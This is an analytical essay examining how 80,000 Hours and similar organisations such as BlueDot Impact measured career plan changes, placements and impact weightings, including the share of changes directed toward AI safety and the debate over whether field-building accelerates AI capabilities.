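Five of the 13 people already on the list seemed to have made a second significant change, but staff did not count them again. Most of the 18 who failed the criteria had given vague answers or said they intended to change their plans in future. Staff suspected some would have qualified if asked for more detail, but left them out to be cautious. A quarter of the 72 people who said yes and were not already on the list therefore failed a fairly lenient test, which is a good reason not to count a yes alone as a changed plan.

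### Why the later table shows only 26 changes for 2013

By the end of 2015, the total had reached 453 significant plan changes. The yearly figures in 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* look very different from those published before.

| Published in | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 analysis | 14 | 34 | 59 | – | – |
| May 2015 review | – | – | 37 | 81 | 70 (to April) |
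| Update covering all of 2015 | – | – | 26 | 74 | 353 |

The 2014 analysis sorted cases by when people changed their minds, while the later tables sort them by when 80,000 Hours recorded the change. 80,000 Hours only began collecting cases in 2013, so the first two years in the later tables are blank, and it presumably counted cases from the January 2014 survey under 2014. This difference in dating explains most of the fall from 59 to 37.

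The number fell further, to 26, for two reasons. When someone reported another, more valuable change, staff moved that person to the later year. Staff also withdrew some cases because of new information. These corrections took 18 people out of the 2013 and 2014 columns, but 80,000 Hours did not publish how many it had moved and how many it had withdrawn, so readers can't work out from the table how often a reported change turned out to be wrong.

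The jump to 353 does not show that influence rose fivefold in a single year. Some of the growth is probably real, since the website had more than three times as many visitors in 2015 as in 2014. But 80,000 Hours was also getting better at finding cases. Its *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) reports that responses to its continuous survey rose from about 3 a month to about 12, largely because it had improved the request on its website. Over roughly the same period, the monthly number of plan changes it credited to online content rose from 1.3 to 6.5. Moving people into later years also raised the recent figures and lowered the older ones.

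The count soon became too easy to increase. 80,000 Hours had aimed for 50 plan changes a month by October 2016, and recorded more than 200 that month. 80,000 Hours (2016) explained that in October 2015 it had started scoring each change for its expected impact, so that it could not raise its total simply by adding many small changes.

### Who answered and who judged the answers

The surveys reached people who were already following 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours advertised the 2014 survey through social media, its blog and its newsletter, and wrote to about twenty people individually. An email to members worked best and quickly brought in about fifty responses. Four out of five respondents called themselves active supporters of effective altruism. The 32% who said yes therefore came from a friendly, self-selected group, and we can't apply that percentage to readers in general.

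To encourage replies, 80,000 Hours offered a $100 prize draw in 2014 and a $200 one in 2015. This seems a minor problem, since the winner was a random respondent and reporting a changed plan didn't improve anyone's chances. The draws may have attracted some people with little to report, which would have lowered the percentage of respondents who reported a change without adding to the number who did.

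Relying on people to volunteer reports can also make the count too low. Many people who change their plans after reading something never tell the publisher, and 80,000 Hours argued that there were probably many such cases. It also pointed out that it had several thousand engaged users by the end of 2013, and thought it plausible that 1% of them would change their plans because of its content. Both points are reasonable and support the claim that 80,000 Hours influenced some people's plans, but they don't help to check the particular cases on the list.

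The organisation's own staff did that checking. Todd analysed the 2014 survey himself, with comments from colleagues, and described his decisions as a judgement call liable to bias. By 2016, according to 80,000 Hours (2016), staff were confirming or rejecting every new case each week. As a safeguard in the 2014 analysis, staff wrote descriptions of 20 randomly chosen changes and asked the people concerned to correct them. But the standard email told people they were on a list of "plan changes we've caused". Someone who read this would probably correct a wrong job title, but might not mention that a flatmate had influenced them more.

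80,000 Hours thought its influence on the 107 was more likely to be overstated than understated, because most of them supported it and might not realise how much other effective altruism groups would have changed their plans anyway. But it also pointed out that many had moved into unusual careers that hardly anyone outside the movement was recommending. That makes it likely that effective altruism influenced them, but doesn't show which group did. Four survey respondents commented that they found it hard to separate 80,000 Hours from the movement's other organisations.

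80,000 Hours said it would like to outsource future evaluations and perhaps run a randomised trial of its coaching. Its later experience suggests outside checking would have lowered the figures. Ajeya Cotra asked follow-up questions of people behind its best results, and estimated from their answers that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Staff had examined those cases more closely than ordinary survey answers, so the early count is unlikely to be more accurate than the 2018 evaluation. 80,000 Hours has since said it would be very unlikely to take someone's word that it had changed the direction of their career.

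Another objection came from a critic named Michael, who commented on a fundraising post from late 2016 that 80,000 Hours counted it as a success both when someone left a high-paid job to work directly on a problem and when someone else did the reverse. Both changes could be improvements if each person moved to work that suited them better, but that is much harder to show. The organisation answered that most people were leaving ordinary careers, and that it might not count a switch between two good options. Its 2014 survey partly supports this. About 63% of those who changed plans had moved from conventional careers to ones it recommended, while 22% were already in effective altruist careers and had switched to something they thought was better.

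### Plans that people may not carry out

In the 2014 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked whether people had followed through. It reported the answers of 63 people with significant plan changes:

| Answer | People |
| --- | --- |
| Had taken significant steps | 28 |
| Had taken small steps | 8 |
| Had run into difficulties and might not follow through | 2 |
| Too early to say | 8 |
| No answer | 17 |

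From this, 80,000 Hours concluded that most of the changes had led or would lead to different behaviour. Of the 38 people who described some progress or difficulty, 28 (74%) had taken significant steps, which is 44% of all 63 people. The two percentages differ largely because 17 people left the question blank. 80,000 Hours presumed that not enough time had passed for them, which is plausible because many were students, but people who had dropped a plan might also skip the question. "Significant steps" included larger donations as well as new jobs, so not all 28 had changed career.

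80,000 Hours' *How well are our programs performing?* gave a suitably wide forecast that between 40% and 90% of the 107 would follow through, at least over the next couple of years. It cited the case studies, in which almost everyone who'd had enough time to act on their plans had done so. That is encouraging, but more than half of the case studies were of people picked for their impact or dedication.

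80,000 Hours admitted that it had little data on what happens after the first couple of years. It hoped that people would persist because many had come to care more about doing good and had joined a community that would encourage them. In May 2015 it still knew of nobody who had given up on a high-impact career. But it relied heavily on a newsletter and a website to find out, and someone who had lost interest would probably have stopped reading both.

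80,000 Hours later followed people for longer. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a staff member explained that the organization contacted people once a year about their earlier plan changes, and continued for several years where its influence seemed particularly large. This is an improvement for the biggest cases, but it does less for the ordinary ones, which made up most of the count.

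Plans can also change again quickly. Niel Bowerman, a climate physicist in the random ten, first switched to considering a finance career so that he could donate, then decided a few months later to work for effective altruist organisations instead. If 80,000 Hours had surveyed him in between, it would have recorded the wrong career.

The most extreme case is Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the 13 people Todd picked out in 2014. He was then a physics student at MIT with a job offer from a trading firm. He hadn't donated anything yet, but he planned to give about £100,000 over three years and perhaps $1 million a year after that, and he gave 80,000 Hours most of the credit. He went on to earn a great deal, as planned, so even a perfect record of whether people kept to their plans would have listed him as a success for years. In November 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and prosecutors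 later indicted him. 80,000 Hours has said it deeply regrets featuring him as a positive example.

### People the advice put off

The 2015 definition counted a change only if the person believed it would increase their impact. It left out anyone who thought the advice had made their career worse, whereas a measure of net influence would have subtracted them.

Michael raised this problem too. He found the website's pop-ups and frequent emails abrasive, and argued that the organisation's figures included the value of its marketing but none of the damage. 80,000 Hours replied that it worried about this a lot but had seen no convincing evidence that it was putting many people off. It said visitors were, if anything, less likely to leave its site immediately than visitors to a standard website. But that statistic doesn't count people who read for an hour and then conclude that the whole field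 is not for them.

In its 2015 review, 80,000 Hours said it had let itself become too closely associated with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It believed this had driven away people who would otherwise have been interested. It had no estimate of how many, and it subtracted nothing from the 188.

### How many of the changes concerned AI safety

Earning to give was also the most common choice in the early data. It was the preferred plan of 39 of the 107 people in the 2014 analysis. In the random sample of 20 people, 12 had become more likely to pursue it, six had become more likely to work for an effective altruist organisation, and three had moved towards reducing existential risk.

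Only one of the 20 changes was explicitly about AI. Edward Green, a programmer, became convinced during an internship at 80,000 Hours that AI was probably the most important cause. He was still considering the same three kinds of programming career, but decided to donate 2.5–5% of his income and intended to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He would probably not have counted under the 2015 definition, because his career options had not changed and he gave less than 10%. None of the 20 had taken a job in AI safety. Because the sample is so small, the share of the whole group whose changes concerned AI could be anywhere between about 1% and 25%.

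For the next 81 cases, 80,000 Hours reported only that the changes looked similar at first glance. In October 2016, it began systematically asking people which problem they planned to work on. Its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) gives the answers of 415 people who had changed their plans. Of these, 26% chose AI risk, fewer than chose economic empowerment in poor countries (37%), health in poor countries (36%) or climate change (32%). People could choose several problems, so many of the 26% may have had no firm intention of working on AI.

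A stricter count gives a much smaller share. In its fundraising post, 80,000 Hours said it had found 46 people in 2015 and 2016 who wanted to do AI safety research, were concerned about existential risk, had studied a relevant quantitative subject and had switched towards this path because of its advice. It recorded roughly 1,750 plan changes in those two years, so these 46 people account for less than 3%. The figure does not show how many of them had found a job.

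AI safety was also uncommon among the changes that staff considered most valuable. Of 32 such changes in 2015 and 2016, two led to AI safety research, one to building the field and one to graduate study in machine learning. Half led to jobs at effective altruist organisations. The mix then shifted quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists technical AI safety and other AI roles first among the main destinations of that year's 50 highly rated changes.

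## Weighting changed plans by expected impact

80,000 Hours came to believe that some of its plan changes were more than 100 times as valuable as others, but its simple count weighted them all equally. If that is right, the count can rise while the total good done falls. Its staff compared this to a company in which some customers spend 100 times as much as others, so the company can shrink even as it gains customers.

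From October 2015 the organisation corrected for this by multiplying each change by its score for expected impact. It called the weighted total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPCs.

### How staff scored a change

80,000 Hours started with scores of 0.1, 1 and 10. During 2017 staff decided that the changes in the top group differed from one another by a factor of 100 or more, so they added scores of 100 and 1,000.

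| Score | Typical change | Number recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | A move to build skills, with little sign that the person will use them on a pressing problem | 1,618 by November 2017 |
| 1 | A pledge to give away 10% of income, or graduate study aimed at a pressing problem | 1,986 by December 2018 |
| 10 | A job at a highly effective organisation, or donations of over $100,000 a year | 133 by December 2018 |
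| 100 | A larger shift into a more senior position | 20 by December 2018 |
| 1,000 | One exceptional case, which staff valued at $20 million | 1 by December 2018 |

Staff chose the scores, often after contacting the person. Each score combined staff's guesses about how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do as a result.

The scores were forecasts, and those for AI safety were often long-range. One of the highest-rated examples in the 2016 review was Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate who had been fairly sure of going to medical school. She decided to work on AI safety after reading 80,000 Hours' articles and attending its workshop and coaching at a conference. At the time of the review, she had been accepted to a machine learning programme at Cambridge, was waiting to hear about funding, and was still years away from any AI safety research.

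As 80,000 Hours moved towards AI, a larger share of the people with changes rated 10 were not yet having an impact. In 2016 it judged that 72% of them already were. In 2017, when technical AI safety was its largest focus, the figure was 40%. 80,000 Hours said that over 15 people were in or heading for graduate school to work on technical AI safety because of its advice, and that one of them had published a paper on the subject.

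A few high scores can make up much of the total. Suppose an organisation records 100 changes rated 0.1, 20 rated 1 and 3 rated 10. The total is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 points, so three people out of 123 account for half of it. If it turns out that one of those three would have switched anyway, the total falls by 10 points, as much as if all 100 changes rated 0.1 were removed.

The scale had no negative scores for its first three years. In 2018, the organisation 80,000 Hours began tracking cases in which it had made someone's career worse or the person had done harm. It recorded four changes rated −1 and one rated −10, which took 14 points off an all-time total of about 6,000. It said it had probably missed many such cases.

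### Nearly five times the changes, about twice the points

Weighting made a large difference to the 2015 figures. New recorded changes rose from 74 in 2014 to 353 in 2015, while the weighted total rose only from 148.7 to 326.9. The average change was worth 2.0 points in 2014 and 0.9 in 2015.

A breakdown in the 2017 review shows why, although its totals differ somewhat because staff had re-rated some cases and ended each year in November. From 2014 to 2015, the number of changes rated 0.1 rose from 7 to 90 and the number rated 1 rose from 57 to 144, while the number rated 10 stayed at 11. The organisation was finding many more small changes but no more large ones, which the plain count did not show.

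Weighting also changes the cost estimates. 80,000 Hours' total spending to date, divided by all the changes it had recorded, was £5,661 per change at the end of 2013 and £1,088 two years later, a fall of about 80%. The cost per point fell by about 30%, from £1,177 to £821. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency came from recording cheaper and smaller changes.

### From points to value for money

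80,000 Hours compared plan changes with costs before it introduced points. By the end of 2013 it had spent £147,000, and its staff estimated that they could have donated a further £233,000 if they had taken well-paid jobs instead. Together, these amounts came to roughly £3,500 for each of the 107 plan changes it knew of at the time.

80,000 Hours made three estimates to judge whether the changed plans justified its costs. In the first, the 39 people who planned to earn money to give expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years, and credited the organisation with £700,000 of that, nearly twice its costs. The second assumed that 107 people each shifted a fifth of their plans for the next four years, which would redirect about 85 years of work. The organisation had used 13 years of staff time and enough money to pay for about five more, so the redirected work would have to become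 about 20% more valuable to make up for the staff time and money. For the third, staff looked at 13 of the most valuable cases and thought that these alone probably justified the costs. They concluded that the changes were worth between one and ten times their cost.

Only the labour estimate, of the three, applies directly to someone entering AI safety research, and it's also the weakest. It relies on the unmeasured 20% shift and assumes that the new careers were better than the old ones, and whether they were better is much of what a donor would want to know.

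The cost looked far lower when measured per point. In its 2016 essay *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, 80,000 Hours divided about £700,000 of spending by about 1,500 points and got £470 per point. Adding the value of what staff could have done instead raised this to roughly £1,000. The essay compared this cost with the value of pledges to give 10% of income. People who took the pledge because of 80,000 Hours made up 13% of the year's points, and the charity that runs the pledge valued each one at £58,000 in extra donations. That comes to £7,540 per point, before counting any change of career. But only 5% of the pledged money in 2016 went to research on existential risk, so this calculation is of very little use to a funder of AI safety.

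The essay also reports a survey of 20 of the largest donors among the plan changers, which asked how much of their giving was due to 80,000 Hours. Fifteen replied. Counting only what they had already given, the organisation had raised about 50p for each pound of its costs. Including what they expected to give by 2019, the figure was £4.50, and including their lifetime pledges, it was £12.70. These figures differ only in how much future giving they count, so the higher ones rely more on donors doing what they intend.

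80,000 Hours used these figures in late 2016 to seek at least £1.7 million from donors, telling them that £500 was very little to spend on influencing a young graduate's career. It pointed out that the average American graduate earned about £54,000 a year, so one year of work on a top problem had a market value over 100 times the cost. This comparison treats the whole year's work as a result of the advice. If the advice made the person only 5% more likely to do that work, the ratio would be about five, even if the person's alternative had no value.

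Michael, who had objected to counting opposite career moves as successes, also objected to the value per point because he thought it depended on a long chain of assumptions, none of which had compelling evidence. 80,000 Hours replied that it left out people who said they would have taken the pledge anyway. It also argued that evidence about filling skills shortages will always be weak, so donors who insist on strong evidence will never fund such work. That's a fair reason to fund something uncertain, but it doesn't make an estimate of £7,540 per point more reliable.

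The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, used the weighted count in its case for a grant. It cited about 1,500 IASPCs, some 900 of them from 2016, and said it believed that 80,000 Hours had a good record of causing people to change their plans.

### Ten people and most of the value

In 2017, 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the monetary value of its most valuable plan changes. For each one, staff estimated how much extra money donors would have had to give to two funds, one for building the effective altruism community and one for the long-term future, to do as much good as the change. The estimates were supposed to account for the chance that the person would have changed plans anyway or would drop out, the value of what they gave up, and any delay. In most cases, at least two people outside the organisation also made estimates.

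| Group | People | Estimated value | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most valuable change | 1 | $20.0 million | 36% |
| Next nine | 9 | $15.2 million | 27% |
| Others rated 10 or more | 90 | $9.0 million | 16% |
| Rated 1 | about 1,500 | $10.5 million | 19% |
| Rated 0.1 | about 1,600 | $1.1 million | 2% |

On these figures, ten people out of about 3,200 account for 63% of the value, and the top 3% account for 79%. A year earlier the organisation had guessed that the top 5% might account for half.

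The total of $55.8 million was 29 times what 80,000 Hours had spent, and 9.6 times the cost when the organisation included the value of what its staff could have achieved elsewhere. For 2015 and earlier, it valued a year of staff time at $25,000 in forgone donations. For 2017 it used $528,000, based on a survey of what effective altruist organisations would pay to keep their recent hires.

The concentration is plausible, since careers probably differ enormously in what they achieve, and it would be surprising if the founder of a research institute and a student switching courses were worth about the same. But its size is uncertain, because these are estimates and the method treated the groups differently. Staff examined the top ten one by one, while the figure of $7,000 for a change rated 1 came from a random sample of ten people, which could easily miss one very valuable case among 1,500.

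The individual estimates were also very uncertain. The estimate for the most valuable change ranged from $700,000 to $60 million. The low estimate was below zero for two of the top ten changes and exactly zero for three more. Only $10.2 million of the top ten's $35.2 million came from work or donations that had already happened. If the estimates of past value were right, that was still 1.8 times the organisation's total costs, including the value of what staff might have done elsewhere.

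When a few plan changes make up much of the total, one person can determine whether the programmes appear to be improving. Staff said they would have valued the top change at around $3 million in 2016, so re-rating this one person added $17 million in a year. The number of new points fell in 2018, but it would have risen by 31% if the single change rated 1,000 in the previous year were excluded.

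For day-to-day work, the cost of a change rated 10 may be more useful. In September 2017, 80,000 Hours spent $65,000 and made a rough forecast, based on recent results, that the month's work would lead to eight such changes within 18 months. Each would cost about $8,100, or about $42,000 counting the value of what staff could have done instead. 80,000 Hours valued a typical change rated 10 at about $110,000, which is a return of 2.6 to 1 on the higher cost, much lower than 29 to 1.

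The 2018 review estimated that 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 years of core staff time, although its totals of $3.2 million and 6,000 points give about $53,000. 80,000 Hours thought that the typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work about as useful as a year from its own staff, which is more than double the staff time used. Donors and researchers it asked valued such changes at $1 million to $3 million each. If the organisation overstated its impact by a factor of two, as Ajeya Cotra found, the estimate based on staff time falls close to break-even, but the lowest dollar valuation, halved to $500,000, is still about ten times the financial cost.

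### Years of work instead of points

After Cotra's follow-up, five changes that had been worth 100 points or more failed a stricter standard. 80,000 Hours also found that staff had scored inconsistently. In 2018 they had become stricter about what deserved a 10, which lowered that year's number by about 20%. Many donors had not found the points useful, and the points often hadn't helped staff set priorities.

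80,000 Hours spent about one person-year in 2019 designing two replacements. One is an in-depth study of a small number of the most valuable career changes. It measures them in discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs), which are years of high-impact work adjusted for importance and timing. The other covers more people with simpler rules. The DIPY dates from the 2019 review, which 80,000 Hours (2020) published after hearing from some of its largest donors.

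The case studies behind the DIPY are confidential. Its name suggests a calculation of roughly this form, though 80,000 Hours' own version may differ:

value = Σ *d*ᵗ × *p*ₜ × (*a* − *b*)

The sum runs over future years *t*, starting at zero. *p*ₜ is the chance that the person would not be in the new job in year *t* without the advice, and *d* is a discount factor that makes later years count for less. *a* is the value of a year in the new job, measured against a year of excellent work at the height of a career, and *b* is the value of a year in the job they would have had otherwise.

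For example, Michael Page thought in 2016 that without 80,000 Hours there was a 75% chance he would still be a lawyer giving away much of his income, and a 50% chance that he would be one five years later. If the chance falls steadily, the advice gained him about 3.1 years of direct work over those five years. Discounting each year by 10% relative to the one before reduces this to 2.6. If a year in his new job was worth half a peak year, and the donations he gave up were worth a fifth of one, the gain is 2.6 × 0.3, or about 0.8 peak years. The chances are Page's estimates, but the discount and the two values are invented. His later estimate of two years would lower the result to about 0.6.

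For the new evaluations, 80,000 Hours separated changes in the long-term direction of someone's career from changes that happened sooner than they would have otherwise. It required stronger evidence for changes in direction, and began drafting case studies with more detailed questions about other influences. It also found that it had overvalued some cases where people started sooner. Someone who enters AI policy two years later may have two more years of legal or government experience and do better work from the first day, so starting early is worth less than two years of work.

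The simpler measure is the criteria-based plan change, or CBPC. In the 2022 user survey, a person counted if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 respondents who said the organisation had increased their impact, 266 met these criteria. If each of them correctly put the chance at exactly 30%, the advice would have caused about 80 of the 266 changes. Staff also picked out 19 of the cases as the most impressive and 69 as moderately impressive, which brings back some of the judgement the fixed criteria were meant to avoid.

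The 80,000 Hours review of 2020 reports 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 new top plan changes (staff added 12 and withdrew one). It also lowered the estimated number of changes per staff member by 20% for 2018 and 2019 and raised the estimate for 2016 and 2017.

In the discussion of the *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023), Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022, told a reader that CBPCs and DIPYs had both replaced IASPCs in 2019. He would have liked a single figure that the organisation could treat as a company treats revenue, but had never managed to make one good enough. The DIPY came closest, but he said it took hundreds of hours to produce and lagged by years. Different staff gave different scores to the same case, and so did the same person at different times. He added that people might overstate the organisation's role when its own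 staff asked the questions, and that the DIPY captured only a small fraction of the impact and ignored side effects on others.

Mayer instead weighed several sources together, including outside surveys, the user survey, the case studies and data on how people used the services. Only some of this is public. A colleague, Cody Fenwick, described the summary of the user survey as the best measure of changed careers that the organisation could share. The organisation's mistakes page, last updated in early 2023, refers readers to the organisational reviews for its current thinking. The review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports measures of activity, such as calls, ratings and hours of engagement.

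### Whether a changed career does good or harm

All of these weightings depend on how much good the new careers do, and people disagree enormously about that for AI safety. An outside researcher who assessed 80,000 Hours for potential donors praised the thought behind the DIPY but argued that its impact adjustment was probably the biggest source of uncertainty. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far away, or that drawing people into the field backfires, could calculate a total of zero or well below zero.

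Suppose a service leads ten people into AI safety and ten into global health, and values each AI career at one peak year and each health career at a tenth of one. The total is 11 peak years, 10 of them from AI. For the same advice and the same people, the total falls to 1 if the AI careers are worth nothing, and to −1 if each does harm equal to a fifth of a peak year.

80,000 Hours' scores depended heavily on its views about which problems mattered. By 2018, all of the plan changes it rated 100, and most of those it rated 10, concerned global catastrophic risks or work such as building effective altruism. In 2017 it had told donors that its dollar estimates were useful only to people who broadly shared its views, though it added that its top cases included work on global poverty and animal welfare. Someone who had built a similar scoring system for Animal Advocacy Careers replied to the outside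 researcher that such scores can help staff make decisions even if outsiders reject some of the values behind them. That is reasonable in principle, but 80,000 Hours had found that its points often did not help its staff make decisions.

A successful recruit could do harm in several ways. 80,000 Hours worried in 2017 that its articles might encourage unqualified people to enter AI policy, where mistakes can be damaging. In 2018 it added that newcomers can make a field harder to coordinate, even if each looks useful individually, and that the people it attracted might have worse judgement than those already there. It doubted that these problems were bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

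A more specific worry is that people recruited for safety will speed up AI development. The 2016 review lists among its successes a person who took a job at a leading company trying to build artificial general intelligence. Someone who joins such a company to work on safety may later move to a team that makes its models more capable, or may do safety research that also makes the models more useful and so easier to sell.

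Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has replied that because far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable, one more person should make a bigger difference to safety. A supporter of the argument illustrated it with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the programme's graduates went into capabilities.

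If the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters, and it starts at one to ten, then one new safety researcher offsets ten new capabilities researchers, because both fields grow by the same proportion. Real programmes seem to do much better than that. An analysis of MATS alumni found 78% working on alignment, including independent researchers, and 1.4% on capabilities. A later comment from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of eight people in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Even then, a capabilities researcher would have to do eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the programme's benefit.

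This argument is weakest where it assumes that the ratio is what matters. In the invented example, the number of people making AI more capable also rises by 5%. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, those 500 extra people may make it arrive sooner, and the 500 new safety researchers have to achieve enough to make up for the lost time. Some critics also doubt that all the jobs counted as safety jobs reduce the risk. They argue that making today's models more reliable speeds up their use and may do little to solve the harder problem of controlling systems much more capable than people. On that view, even a programme that sent nobody into capabilities research could do harm.

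Averages can also hide the most important cases. Critics of field-building point out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. One critic suggested that if those efforts are to blame for the companies, field-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Others reply that the efforts must then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and that without this movement the world might face the same technology with less understanding of its dangers. They add that so much money and talent now comes into AI from elsewhere that a new training course or advising service is unlikely to speed up AI development much.

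The last reply seems right about an ordinary recruit, because a company that can hire from a large pool of engineers loses little if one of them never hears about AI safety. The reply is less convincing for the rare person who starts a company or leads a major advance. 80,000 Hours' own figures suggest that ten people in 3,200 account for most of the good, and a similarly small number might account for most of the harm. Staff found the top ten by searching for their best cases and studying them closely, whereas the five negative scores came from a record that they thought was missing many cases.

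## Tracking job placements and course graduates

Advising services and course providers keep records of placements, meaning cases where someone took a job or other position they found through the service. They do so because anyone can check whether a person has started work at an AI safety organisation, whereas scoring a changed plan takes judgement. These records don't show whether the person would have got the same job anyway, and organisations differ greatly in how hard they try to find out.

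### Jobs found on a job board

80,000 Hours listed 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024, and users clicked through to them 961,519 times. By its 2025 review, it knew of 142 people who had got a position in 2024 that they found on the board. That is about one person for every 39 vacancies, or for every 6,800 clicks. Some of the 142 got volunteer projects or grants instead of jobs. The board also covered many causes, and staff only began to reorient it towards AI in 2025, so the number who got AI safety jobs must be smaller than 142.

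80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high. It usually learns of a placement only when somebody reports it, and people who have just started a new job have little reason to report where they saw the advert. Reports also arrive late. At the time of the review, 80,000 Hours knew of only 40 placements for 2025, probably due more to this delay than to the board's performance.

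80,000 Hours found many more placements by asking employers. It surveyed 91 organisations for its update on late 2025 and learned of about 181 new placements. Some of these people may have started in earlier years, so the board did not necessarily do better than in 2024, when the count was 142. But the survey supports the suspicion that the earlier records had missed many people.

The employers also reported on applicant quality. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of the top candidates came through the job board. The median employer rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, the same as in 2024, although it was sending more weak candidates than before. The 20.8% is a large share for one website, but the true share across all employers could be quite different. Half of the organisations surveyed are missing from the figure, and those that get few good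 applicants from the board may have been less likely to work out an answer.

Employers might have found many of these candidates without the board. Most organisations also advertise on their own websites, and news of vacancies spreads through newsletters and friends. Someone who browses a board of high-impact jobs is already looking for one, and might well have seen the same advert elsewhere soon afterwards. The board probably matters most for little-known employers and for applicants who don't know anyone in the field.

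This uncertainty is larger than the undercount. The board changed 14 outcomes if it made the difference for one in ten of the 142, and 71 if it made the difference for half. If the true count is three times higher, the range is 43 to 213. An employer can usually find out where an applicant saw the advert, but not where else they would have looked.

Other organisations may count the same people. The placements include the Horizon Fellowship, which leads to policy work, and MATS. Someone who finds MATS through the job board and then joins a research group could appear in the results of both MATS and the organisation that runs the job board.

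### Headhunting and a stricter test

When a headhunter is involved, employers have a better idea of whom they would otherwise have hired, because they know whom they were already considering. For 2025, 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering. It also reported running 491 searches since 2023 and knowing of 24 placements in which its efforts had at least some effect on the search.

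| People placed | Period | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2023 to the 2025 review | The headhunters' work had some effect on the search |
| 15 | 2025, up to the same review | The employer was not considering the person, who had not applied |
| More than 40 | Start of 2025 to August 2026 | The service helped to place the person |

The 15 placements are probably among the 24. The other nine could be from 2023 and 2024, or from 2025 if they failed the stricter test. So these numbers don't show that headhunting went from nine successes in two years to 15 in a few months.

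The number of searches is also somewhat uncertain. Of the 491 searches, 80,000 Hours ran 98 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, which leaves 264 for 2025. It ran 100 in the second quarter of 2025 and no more than 47 in any earlier quarter, so it had run at most 147 that year by the end of June. The rest presumably came during the summer, when a new automated system let staff send out 10 to 20 lists a week, unless 80,000 Hours counted searches differently in different places. Taken at face value, 24 placements from 491 searches is about one in 20. Many of the searches were so recent that the employers may not have hired anyone yet, so the final rate should be higher.

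80,000 Hours's test doesn't establish its claim that the people in the 15 cases took roles that would probably have stayed empty otherwise. For example, if an AI policy institute has two acceptable applicants for a post but hires a third person suggested by a headhunter, that person passes the test, even though the institute would otherwise have hired one of the first two.

Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, examined 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. She argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job (the problem of replaceability). 80,000 Hours, with its 15 cases, was the only organisation she found that came close to examining the employer's side of this. It could go further with little extra effort by asking each hiring manager who the next choice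 was and whether that person would have received an offer.

The headhunters' more recent figures are larger but less strict. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a job advert from the summer of 2026, gives a one-in-six chance that the eventual hire was on the list. If all 187 searches from the previous quarter end in a hire, about 31 of the people hired will have been on the list. Some of them may have already applied or been friends of the hiring manager, in which case the list did not affect their hiring.

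The same advert shows how such records can help an organisation improve. About half of the people hired were never in the database, and closer to two-thirds for the most important searches. If half were in the database but only a sixth were put on a list, the search identified about a third of the eventual hires it could have found. 80,000 Hours could therefore improve its results by adding people to the database or learning more about those already in it, and it was hiring someone to do both.

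For quicker feedback, the team counts "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't already known about. It counted 647 in the last quarter of 2025. This is a better measure than the number of names sent because it excludes people the employer already knew. However, most leads don't end in a job.

### How 123 course graduates became 20

Course providers have an advantage over job boards because they know who their students are and can look up what they did afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* (2024) is a rare published attempt to estimate how many of the graduates working in AI safety needed the course to get there.

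BlueDot first checked applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles, experience and career plans from the start of 2022. Two years later it searched for each person online and sent a survey. This is better than relying on the survey alone, since people who had moved on to something else might not have answered.

| Step | People |
| --- | --- |
| Applied | 450 |
| Received an offer | 342 |
| Worked roughly full time on AI safety two years later | 123 |
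| Already worked in the field when they applied | −18 |
| New to the field | 105 |
| Had already wanted a career in AI safety | −85 |
| Had expressed no interest in such a career | 20 |

BlueDot posted the same analysis on the forum LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), with the subtitle "5→37% working on AI safety" (123 out of 342 is 36%). A reader could easily take the subtitle to mean that the course raised the share by about 30 percentage points, but BlueDot estimates that the course brought in 20 people out of 342, or about 6%.

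Even the figure of 20 is higher than BlueDot's reasoning supports. When BlueDot explains that reasoning, it says that *most* of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in its conclusion it counts all 20.

BlueDot had grounds for its estimate, since it compared what these people planned in early 2022 with what they did later. But they had all applied for a course on AI alignment, so they were at least curious about the subject, and AI risk became a common topic in the news after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some of them might have joined the field by 2024 without taking any course. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it had little idea who attended the sessions or did the reading, so a few of the 123 may barely have taken part.

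On the other hand, some of the 85 who already wanted to enter the field might have failed without help, since many people plan a career change and never make it. If only 12 of the 20 needed the course, and so did one in ten of the 85, the total number who needed it is still about 20.

BlueDot credits the course with getting the other 85 into useful roles sooner. If it saved each of them three months, that would add up to about 21 years of work, or roughly two ten-year careers. Under that assumption, the 20 matter far more than the 85, so it's worth counting them accurately.

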